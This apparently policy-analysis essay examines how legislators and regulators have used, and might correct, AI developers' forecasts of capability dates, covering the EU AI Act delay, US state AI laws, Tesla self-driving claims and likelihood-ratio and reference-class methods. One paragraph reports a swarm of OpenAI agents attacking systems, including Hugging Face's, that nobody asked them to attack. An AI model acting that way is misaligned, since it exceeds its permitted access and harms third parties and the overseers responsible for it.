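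The White House did more. In October 2023, three months after the hearing, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But seven companies had promised the White House a few days before the hearing that they would test their models, so the administration was already acting on the issue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months before the start of the period Amodei had warned about.

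In November 2026, more than three years after the hearing, the Trump administration told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check their customers and the sequences they order. This policy addresses part of the danger described in the testimony, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The testimony passes the first test because a senator cited the date as a reason to legislate, but it fails the second because the law he wanted did not follow.

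### Human reasoning by 2026

Ursula von der Leyen's forecast also came from developers, although she presented it as the Commission's own. At the EU's annual budget conference in May 2025, she said that officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 when they negotiated the current budget, and that they now expected it in 2026. Documents released after the speech showed where the claim came from. On 10 November, 73 scientists published a request for the Commission to withdraw it (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that they objected to the Commission's reliance on remarks by Altman, Amodei and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang.

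The scientists were right that these remarks were a poor basis for policy. Two of the men were raising money to build AI systems and the third was selling them the chips, so all three had a financial interest in people expecting rapid progress and were not independent sources. The Commission could have compared their dates with those of outside forecasters, or with the first International AI Safety Report, which independent experts had published in January 2025.

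The forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" came true on the most natural reading of "approach", though the phrase is so vague that it would be hard to call the forecast wrong. By September 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that most researchers had expected to remain open for decades, so the forecast was right about hard problems with checkable answers. If the phrase means reasoning reliably through ordinary professional work, Epoch AI's November tests on its own staff's tasks are evidence against the forecast.

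The signatories also said that no data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim now looks too strong, because AI was already progressing quickly on difficult tests in 2025. But the forecast's success does not make the Commission's method good. The Commission could not have known in May 2025 that these executives would prove more accurate than the academic surveys, and the same method would have led it to accept Musk's date for AI smarter than any human.

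In reply, a Commission spokesperson weakened the claim, saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that plans should stay flexible, which fits the speech, where von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The forecast may have helped her make that argument, but there is little sign that it brought forward any AI rule, and six months after the speech the Commission proposed postponing some.

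### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed to delay the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member governments later agreed to make both deadlines fixed dates.

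The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies use these standards to show that they comply, and without them might have to guess what the law required. The other major argument was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential 2024 report that regulation was holding European technology companies back, and in July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders asked for a two-year pause. Neither argument depended on when AI would reach a given ability.

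The delay of AI rules until 2027 mostly concerned the uses of AI in particular fields. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them still began in August 2026. Someone who expected human-like reasoning in 2026 could therefore have supported both the delay and the unchanged enforcement date. This delay is an example of how missing standards and pressure from business can postpone a rule by more than a year without any change in the forecasts.

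### The ten-year freeze on state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze in a New York Times article on 5 June. He understood the wish to avoid 50 different sets of rules, but he thought AI might transform the world in as little as two years. Over ten years, he wrote, "all bets are off" (quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*). He argued that the freeze would prevent states from acting when there was no federal plan to replace their laws.

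His argument works even if his date was far too early. With a slip ratio of 4, a change forecast for two years away would take eight years, and the freeze would still have two years to run. The freeze would end by the time the change arrived only if the ratio were 5 or more. Because the freeze was so long, a legislator could oppose it while believing little of what AI companies predicted.

The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. This matched Amodei's request, but there were many other reasons for it. Forty state attorneys general had objected in May, before his article appeared. Republican governors defended states' right to make their own laws. An early Senate version linked the freeze to federal broadband money, which threatened state budgets. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a five-year compromise, abandoned it because she thought it would not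 protect children or musicians. Tennessee already had a law against AI imitations of singers' voices.

Some opponents did worry about the pace of AI. Two days before Amodei's article, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her argument rested on that uncertainty and did not depend on a date forecast by a developer. The freeze would probably have failed without Amodei's article, though the article gave its opponents the support of a leading AI company.

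Some developers who expected powerful AI soon did not oppose limits on state law. In May 2025 Altman, who expected AGI during Trump's term, told senators how hard it would be for OpenAI to comply with 50 different sets of rules. The federal government kept trying to limit state laws after the vote. AI Now Institute describes an attempt in late 2025 to add such a limit to the annual defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" caused by differing state laws. A 2026 White House proposal for Congress would override such laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, but Congress had not enacted it.

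### Calls to slow down in 2026

The most dramatic warnings came in the second half of 2026. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei's September essay used the phrase "pacing the frontier" in its title and linked to the letter.

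Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months was partly a response to events. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then a global agreement.

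Other laboratory heads endorsed the essay, but most politicians in Washington did not act quickly. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to him. Democrats wanted a stronger response. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI in response to the attack before the chief executives gave their warnings.

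The main federal response came 17 days after the essay, on 29 September, when the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord included independent audits and measures to stop AI systems from gaining unauthorised access, and that Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. Amodei wrote that the accord also recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) was less impressed, and summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

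The accord's timing and content suggest that the September calls had some influence on it. But the White House was also under pressure because congressional elections were weeks away and data centers were unpopular. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, traces the sudden interest in AI reform to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it. A voluntary accord is also much easier for a government to adopt than a law, so the speed of this response is weak evidence of how quickly Congress would act.

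*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October some officials in Washington were losing patience with the chief executives. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, observed that there were still no new federal laws eleven weeks after the September essay.

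Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies with many small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026), who supports regulation, had raised a related concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He objects to letting the industry police itself, and he noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares.

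The charge is stronger against the audits, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, than against the 60-to-90-day wait. The wait would probably slow the leading companies most, because they are the ones using their strongest models to build new ones. Amodei also asked for mandatory tests in 2023, when Anthropic was far from leading the market, and the company recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. None of this shows that his dates are accurate, because a company can sincerely want a rule, benefit from it and still be wrong about when the danger will arrive.

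Congress had a serious bill before these calls began. On 23 July, five days before the employees' letter, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers oversight, independent evaluation and incident reports for frontier models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in only seven weeks. Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. LawAI reports that Trahan gave the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking cybersecurity abilities, as her reason for joining him. A demonstrated ability persuaded her, after three years in which forecasts had not produced such a bill.

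The federal position could change in 2027, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If they pass a law that spring, it will fit Amodei's September 2026 warning, but the election would explain the timing at least as well.

### The laws that California, New York and Illinois passed

While Congress debated, three states adopted binding rules for frontier developers. Below, the details of the New York law come from The Paypers, a payments news service, and those of the Illinois law come from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

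| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

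Before California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities, and he asked a group of experts for advice. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to expand SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

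The record contains a developer's forecast but no date. The experts quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. OpenAI based this forecast on its own test results and adopted the "High" classification three months later. The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the experts' report and mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but give no date for any of these dangers.

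In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act on AI within 18 months, and California and New York both passed their laws in that time. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 only five days before the legislature passed it, when most of the work was done. The veto, the experts' report and the lack of a federal law explain the timing without Anthropic's deadline.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. She said the two states were setting a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. The legislature's version would have taken effect 90 days after signing. The final version takes effect about nine months after that, on 1 January 2027. This date falls within the period when Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI", late 2026 or early 2027.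 The match is probably a coincidence, since many state laws start on 1 January, and concern about the forecast would have been a reason to keep the earlier date rather than negotiate a later one.

Illinois then added the audits that the other two states had left out. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass all three laws. By then he thought such early measures were at least a year behind AI's progress.

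The developers' uncertainty probably affected what these laws require more than when they passed. Anthropic had supported disclosure because it did not know what form the risks would take, and disclosure is the core of all three laws. The experts in California reached a similar conclusion. A company that was sure which danger would arrive, and when, might have asked for a specific test much earlier.

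These laws will be in force for part of the period covered by Amodei's September warning. If the danger he described arrives as early as March 2027, the New York and Illinois rules will have been in effect for about ten weeks, and the first Illinois audits will be at least nine months away.

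## Correcting an interested party's date

A regulator can use a company's date after correcting for the company's stake in it. Ignoring the date would lose what the company knows. The regulator first works out which way the speaker's interest pushes the date and compares the date with what the company tells other audiences. It then replaces the date with one based on the record of similar forecasts, and adjusts that for any evidence those forecasts lacked.

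### Which way the interest pushes

Which way to correct a date depends on the audience as well as the speaker. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) observes that markets reward AI innovation, which gives companies a strong incentive to talk about their AI capabilities. An early date helps a company with investors but can hurt it with an agency that puts extra duties on more capable systems.

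| Audience | What an early date can gain | What a late date can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A higher share price and cheaper capital | Less risk of a lawsuit over a missed date |
| Customers | Sales before the product works | Fewer demands for refunds |
| Recruits | The appeal of joining just before a breakthrough | Little |
| Legislators | Urgency for a rule or exemption that the company wants | A reason to put off a rule that it opposes |
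| Regulators applying existing rules | Faster permits | Escape from duties on advanced systems |
| Courts | Little | An argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm |

The bias in a company's forecast is hardest to judge when the audience is legislators, because the company may want several things from them at once. In 2017 carmakers asked Congress to grant exemptions soon and set standards later. An early date for self-driving cars supported the request for exemptions, while a late date supported the request to delay standards.

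The analyst should write down which way the forecaster's interest would push the date before looking at it. An analyst who sees the date first may call it self-serving because it looks wrong. Sometimes the interest could push the date either way. The regulation Amodei calls for would bind Anthropic, but it might also burden its rivals, and calling for it might make Anthropic's models sound powerful. The analyst can then write "unclear" and rely on the record of similar forecasts. Sceptics with a rival method to promote, such as LeCun, need the same scrutiny.

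### One company, two audiences

In January 2021 Musk said on an earnings call that he was "highly confident" Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. On 9 March California's DMV asked CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's Autopilot software, about such claims. According to the department's memo, quoted in Claims Journal (2021), a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality per CJ" and "Tesla is at Level 2 currently", which means supervised driving. The company also told the department that it might not achieve full self-driving by the end of the year.

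The memo is a DMV official's summary and may not record exactly what Moore said. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) identifies the official as the head of the department's autonomous vehicles branch. The memo became public only because the department released it to PlainSite, a legal advocacy group. But the memo's more cautious account proved right, as no Tesla could drive its owner around unsupervised by the end of 2021.

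A modest description suited Tesla at the DMV because California demands permits and data for systems above Level 2, and an ambitious one suited it on the earnings call. The difference therefore does not show that companies tell regulators the truth and investors something else. The two statements also do not strictly contradict each other, since one described the system in March and the other predicted what it would do by December. An analyst could still learn the basis of the forecast from the comparison, because Tesla told the department that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". He was relying on a trend and had no finished system waiting for release.

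James Coleman, a law professor, similarly compared what companies told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about US renewable fuel rules with what they told shareholders in annual statements. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (2015), he argues that securities regulators should make companies tell investors about any risk they stress to other agencies. Companies might then tone down their complaints to the EPA, which would give the agency less exaggerated information. He also expects regulators to discount a gloomy comment once they find that it conflicts with the company's securities filings.

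This check is limited because filings often describe risks in general terms, without dates or figures to compare. It works best with statements made about the same product within a few months of each other. For example, an analyst can compare Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement with its policy essays from the same autumn.

### What a missed date costs in court

American securities law gives companies little reason to fear making an honest but badly wrong forecast. In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors who said Musk had misled them about self-driving. Their examples included his assurance that drivers could "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk’s Autopilot Marketing* (2024).

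The ruling became known for the word "puffery", which in law means a positive statement too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The newsletter The Fineprint connects the label to safety claims such as "absurdly safe", which are less specific than a date. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that the judge had wider reasons, finding that most of the comments were too general, were not false when Musk made them, or fell under a legal "safe harbor" for statements about the future.

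The investors appealed to the Ninth Circuit and lost in December 2025 (*Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, 2025). The court treated at least four of the eight statements about timing as clearly opinions, though it never used the word "puffery", and found that the investors had not shown that Musk did not honestly believe them. For the others, the investors could not use Tesla's letters to the DMV from late 2020 and March 2021 to prove that earlier statements were false when Musk made them. The investors also had to show fraudulent intent or extreme recklessness, and Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned counted against them. Musk had sold many of his shares, but he sold them after the corrective news came out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter.

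The decision is consistent with earlier ones, though it is not a precedent. In 2018, a judge hearing an investor lawsuit over missed production targets for the Model 3 car wrote that "[f]ederal securities laws do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", as Shearman's *Northern District of California Dismisses Securities Class* reports. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but in 2021 the appeal court held that such internal disagreement did not by itself prove intent, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*.

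There is good reason for this leniency, since companies held liable for every wrong forecast would stop making them and investors would learn less. But the leniency means that an analyst can't treat a date as reliable merely because a chief executive gave it to investors, or because a lawsuit over it failed. The courts decided only that the investors had not made a case for fraud, not that the dates were reasonable.

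Developers still face some penalty. Law360 counts seven AI-related securities lawsuits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Drivers have also brought a class action against Tesla under California consumer law. A judge paused it in January 2026 while the company appealed, according to Mealey's *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026). Customers who paid for a feature may have an easier case than investors.

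### Strategy or honest error

A date can be too early for two reasons. With strategic bias, the speaker gives a date they don't believe because it is more useful than the one they do. With the planning fallacy, the speaker believes the date but has underestimated how long the plan will take. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with finding that people tend to underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of what they plan to do, even when they gain nothing by it.

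Strategic bias should change with the audience, while the planning fallacy should also affect private schedules and budgets. If Northway plans internally for 2030 but its chief executive tells investors 2028, strategy is a likely explanation, though the chief executive may disagree with the plan. If the company has rented depots and hired staff for 2028, it probably believes the date.

Musk's record contains signs of both. He missed dates for a battery event and an insurance product, which looks like the planning fallacy because the delays were embarrassing and announcing later dates would have done little harm. The DMV memo shows that at least one senior engineer was less optimistic than Musk's public statements, but it does not show what Musk believed.

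A regulator can usually correct a date without knowing whether the error comes from strategic bias or the planning fallacy, because the record of past delays includes both. The difference matters more for preventing errors, since heavier penalties or confidential interviews with engineers could reduce strategic bias but would do little about the planning fallacy. It also matters when the audience changes, because a correction learned from a company's sales presentations may be wrong for its testimony against a rule, where the company may prefer a late date.

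### How much a free statement can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how informative such statements can be in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver knows that the sender wants that action shifted in one direction.

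Suppose a developer knows when an ability will arrive and wants the regulator to plan for a date one year too early. If the regulator took dates literally, the developer would subtract a year from the true date. If the regulator added a year to correct for this, the developer would subtract two. The regulator therefore cannot believe an exact date from the developer, though it can believe a rough statement.

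If the regulator thinks every date in the next ten years is equally likely, then in the usual numerical version of the model the developer can credibly convey only whether the date is within seven years or later. The regulator plans for the middle of the range it hears, which is 3.5 years for "within seven" and 8.5 years for "later". A developer that knows the true date is eight years away would like the regulator to plan for seven. Since 8.5 is closer to seven than 3.5 is, the developer has no reason to lie.

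The developer can credibly convey more detail when its interests are closer to the regulator's. If it wanted the date only five weeks too soon, it could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If it wanted the date two and a half years too soon or more, nothing it said would be informative, and the regulator should ignore it.

Unlike the developer in the model, real developers do not know the true date, and they speak many times, so they can lose credibility. They can also show evidence or put money at risk, which gives others more reason to believe them than a bare statement would. By the model's logic, a developer's "soon" may deserve some belief, but "March 2028" may not deserve much more.

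### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how much a particular statement should change a regulator's mind. It is the probability that the company would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if it were false. The regulator starts with a probability, converts it to odds and multiplies:

odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

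Suppose the regulator gives an ability a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the ability were coming in that time, Company A would announce it 95 percent of the time. If it were not, Company A would still make the announcement 80 percent of the time. Its announcement therefore multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability only to about 12 percent. Company B would make the same announcement 50 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent if it were false. Its announcement multiplies the odds by 5, which raises the probability to about 36 percent.

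| Company | Says so if true | Says so if false | Probability after it says so | Probability if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |

When Company A has a real breakthrough, it is more likely than Company B to announce it, but its announcements are weaker evidence because it often makes them without one. A's silence is stronger evidence than B's that there is no breakthrough, because A nearly always predicts success.

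People often overlook the second probability in the ratio, which is the chance that someone would make the forecast even if it were false. Past statements help to estimate it. Musk has promised complete autonomy within about two years in almost every year since 2015. Every promise whose deadline has passed was false, so for him this probability must be close to 100 percent, and another such promise should barely change anyone's estimate.

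Repeated announcements add little evidence for the same reason. An analyst who treated ten announcements by Company A as independent would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and reach a probability of 38 percent. If the company repeats itself whether or not anything has changed, the probability should still be about 12 percent.

### Correcting by reference class

The best source for the starting probability is usually a reference class, a set of similar past forecasts whose outcomes are known. The British government has used this method for public projects for over twenty years. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to increase their time and cost estimates at the start. They should base the increases on their own organization's past errors and use general figures only if they have no such record.

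Those general figures appear in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which draws on a 2002 study of large public projects.

| Type of project | Addition to the planned duration | Two years becomes, with the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 25 months |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 29 months |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 30 months |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 33 months |
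| Equipment and development, including software | 10–54% | 37 months |

The upper figures are averages of past errors at an early planning stage, so many projects did worse. Officials start with the upper figure and reduce it only when someone independent has verified that the team has dealt with a known cause of delay. In the guidance's example, a specialist hospital is expected to take 28 months to build, and adding 39 percent raises the estimate to 39 months. The team then hires experienced contractors and takes other precautions that remove about 24 percent of the usual causes of delay, which lowers the addition to 30 percent and the estimate to about 36 months.

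This rule is a good model for judging forecasts from a company that says it has learned from its mistakes. The discount applied to them should shrink when the company can show what has changed. The Treasury also adds the cost of fixing a problem to the cost of the project. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives an example of a £100 million project with an initial £66 million allowance for optimism. Spending £10 million to prevent a £30 million problem cuts the allowance to £36 million but raises the project's cost to £110 million.

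The percentages do not carry over to new technology. Even the 54 percent for equipment and development, which covers "leading edge projects", is a slip ratio of only 1.54, well below the median of 2.2 for technical claims by self-driving developers other than Tesla. A developer may be promising something that nobody has ever made, whereas governments already know how to build a hospital. Some of the events that self-driving developers forecast have still not happened, so a fixed percentage would leave out the chance that an event never happens. For new technology, it is better to estimate the probability that it will arrive by a given date.

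### A two-year claim, worked through

Suppose a developer says that in two years an AI agent will be able to run a company's accounts without supervision. A regulator wants to know the chance that this happens within three years, which would be a slip ratio of 1.5 or less. The forecasting records of both frontier AI and self-driving developers are relevant, because the claim concerns frontier AI and the agent, like a driverless car, would have to be right almost every time.

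For the self-driving class, 10 percent is a reasonable figure. Developers other than Tesla made nine technical claims, excluding Honda's and Toyota's limited highway systems, and only Aurora's came in at about 1.5. For the frontier class, 65 percent is reasonable. Three of the five settled technical forecasts were met on time, and allowing an extra year would add some that were met late. This figure is mostly judgment, because those forecasts were few and had shorter horizons.

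If the regulator gives the self-driving class a weight of 25 percent and the frontier class 75 percent, the result is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 65% = 51%

Other weights give other answers.

| Weight on self-driving | Weight on frontier AI | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 25% | 75% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 25% | 24% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

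The weights should reflect what the claim requires. For a claim about proving theorems, where failed attempts do little harm, nearly all the weight should go to the frontier class. The self-driving class should get more weight when the claim is about an agent that controls machinery around people, because such an agent is much more like a driverless car. Two people should choose the weights separately, before either calculates the result.

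The Green Book's idea of a switching value helps when officials disagree about how much weight to give the self-driving class. A switching value is the value an assumption would have to take to change the decision. Suppose a rule is worth preparing if the chance of arrival is at least 30 percent. The regulator should then prepare it unless the self-driving class deserves more than about 64 percent of the weight. Two officials who would give that class 25 and 50 percent should therefore both support preparing the rule.

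The frontier figure deserves more attention than the self-driving weight. With the original weights, lowering the figure from 65 to 40 percent reduces the result to about 33 percent, and raising it to 85 percent increases the result to about 66 percent. Varying the self-driving weight between 10 and 50 percent produces a narrower range of results.

The last step is to adjust for evidence that the earlier forecasts lacked. A successful independent trial might qualify, but the developer's own announcement does not, because every forecast in the reference class began with one. If a successful trial were twice as likely when the agent is on schedule as when it is not, the 51 percent would rise to about 68 percent.

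### When a company says a rule is premature

A company that opposes a rule may say that the danger is distant, that compliance would cost too much, or both. There are few good records of forecasts that put a danger too far in the future, but economists have often compared the predicted costs of rules with the actual costs. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys of such comparisons. In every survey, most of the predictions were too high.

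Industry's predictions were usually further off than the regulator's. A 1980 study of five US rules found that industry had overestimated the capital costs of four and the EPA those of three. *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) found that forecasts of price increases from vehicle and fuel rules tended to be too high, and that the EPA's were the closest. For the fuel rules, industry's forecasts ranged from nearly two to six times the actual increase. In 1997, Hart Hodges studied cost estimates, mainly industry's, for twelve environmental and workplace rules. All twelve were too high, and eleven were more than double the actual cost.

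Estimates by governments are less lopsided. Winston Harrington and colleagues found that total costs had been overestimated for about half of 28 rules and underestimated for three, but that estimates of cost per factory or per unit of output were too low as often as too high. The White House budget office found 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates among 40 rules. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs in 34 comparisons, and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits. NADA, which represents US vehicle dealers, reports that the EPA underestimated the cost of truck emission rules by a factor of two to five. NADA has an interest in that conclusion, but its report is a reason not to assume that rules always cost less than predicted.

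Simpson also doubts that frequent overestimates prove bias. The average ratio of predicted to actual cost can exceed 1 even when the predictions are right on average, for the same reason that an ordinary mean of slip ratios overstates delay. Unbiased predictions can also be too high for most rules if a few rules turn out to cost far more than predicted. In a test on 18 pairs of estimates, he found no statistically significant bias, but a sample that small could miss a substantial one.

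His argument does less to explain Hodges's results. Even if 70 percent of unbiased estimates came out too high, all twelve would do so only about 1 percent of the time. The twelve were not a random sample, though, and industry did not produce all of them. According to The American Prospect, the asbestos estimate came from a consulting firm working for the safety regulator, and it was more than double the actual cost because the firm assumed too little would change.

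Honest error may explain much of the gap. Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues (2006), in *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation*, found that predicted costs were often about twice the actual costs, but saw little evidence that companies knowingly gave biased figures. Companies that were unsure how technology would develop tended to choose high figures, and some based them on early drafts that were stricter than the final law. Unexpected innovation caused the largest gaps. Firms that sell pollution controls had the opposite incentive, to make compliance sound cheap. An AI company that sells safety tests or audits would have the same incentive.

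These studies justify checking whether a rule would still be worthwhile at half the cost that industry predicts. They are much weaker evidence on whether a rule is premature. They cover only rules that governments adopted, so they omit any rule that was dropped because it really would have cost too much. They also mostly concern hazards that already existed, such as asbestos, whereas a frontier AI rule may be aimed at an ability that no system has yet. The reason for the errors does carry over. If companies underestimate how quickly they can find a way to comply, a developer's claim that it cannot meet a standard by 2028 deserves some doubt. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a claim that no model will be dangerous by 2028, because that claim isn't about compliance.

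The likelihood ratio applies to these claims as it does to early dates. If a company would call a rule premature 90 percent of the time when it was and 80 percent of the time when it was not, its objection should raise a 50 percent chance that the rule is premature to only about 53 percent. Late dates also need their own reference class. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels expected an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad far too late, with slip ratios of 0.2 and 0.4. At those ratios, an ability claimed to be ten years away would arrive in two to four years. The panels had no obvious stake and were forecasting in a period of unusually fast progress, so that range is better treated as a case to prepare for than as the most likely date.

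An interested party can still be right that a rule is premature. The carmakers who told Congress in 2017 that they lacked the data for safety standards had a valid point, but as Kalra argued, that was a reason to start developing tests. When a company says a rule is too early, a regulator can ask which measurement would make it timely and when the company expects that result. A company that will not name one could keep making the same objection indefinitely.

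### Objections to the discount

A regulator correcting a developer's date lacks some of the developer's information, such as unreleased models, internal test results and road data. This information can make the developer's forecasts more accurate than outsiders'. In 2025 OpenAI signalled its higher biological risk rating three months ahead, while forecasters in the AI Digest survey thought that rating unlikely that year. But OpenAI was describing its own test results and a decision that it would make itself. Ford and GM also had private data about their cars, and they still missed their dates. Regulators should therefore ask for the test results behind a developer's forecast, in confidence if necessary.

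A company's record can also go out of date. If a developer met 3 of its first 20 dates and then 4 of the next 5, its pooled hit rate is 28 percent. Counting only the recent forecasts gives 80 percent, but from a sample of five. Giving the older forecasts half weight gives 37 percent. No formula can determine the right weight, but the analyst can look for a reason for the improvement, such as easier targets or a technology that now works.

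Reference classes need updating as well. In 2004, Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* gave separate adjustments for different classes of British transport projects. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* later added more projects to each class and extended the data to earlier stages of planning. Frontier AI changes much faster than road-building, so a regulator would probably need to revise its figures every few months.

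A discount learned from self-driving cars could be dangerous if applied to frontier AI, which is the most serious worry about this kind of correction. In the worked example, a regulator who used only the self-driving record would estimate a 10 percent chance, while the frontier record suggests 65 percent. Most outside forecasters have recently expected AI progress to come later than it did, so adding years to every date would have made their errors worse. This is a good reason to publish the result for each class alongside the weighted figure. Even a 10 percent chance may be enough to justify preparation if a late rule would do far more harm than an early one.

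The regulator should estimate the probability of a danger before considering its severity, because a forecast date is no more accurate when the predicted danger is greater. If the regulator trusted a date more because the danger was greater, a company could protect any forecast from criticism by describing a worse catastrophe.

Giving up time or money on the strength of a forecast is good evidence of sincerity and makes strategic bias less likely. Defenders of a forecast sometimes cite such actions, including Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks and Ford and Volkswagen's investment in Argo AI. Sincere forecasters are still subject to the planning fallacy, as Argo's investors were. Honest belief can protect a forecaster from a fraud claim, but a regulator needs to know how often dates given with the same conviction have proved correct.

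### When to leave a date alone

Some dates need little or no correction. For example, Waymo kept its promise to extend its existing service to five more cities in 2026. The reference class for such a claim is the company's earlier openings. Adjusting the date for delays across the whole industry would have misled city officials who needed to prepare.

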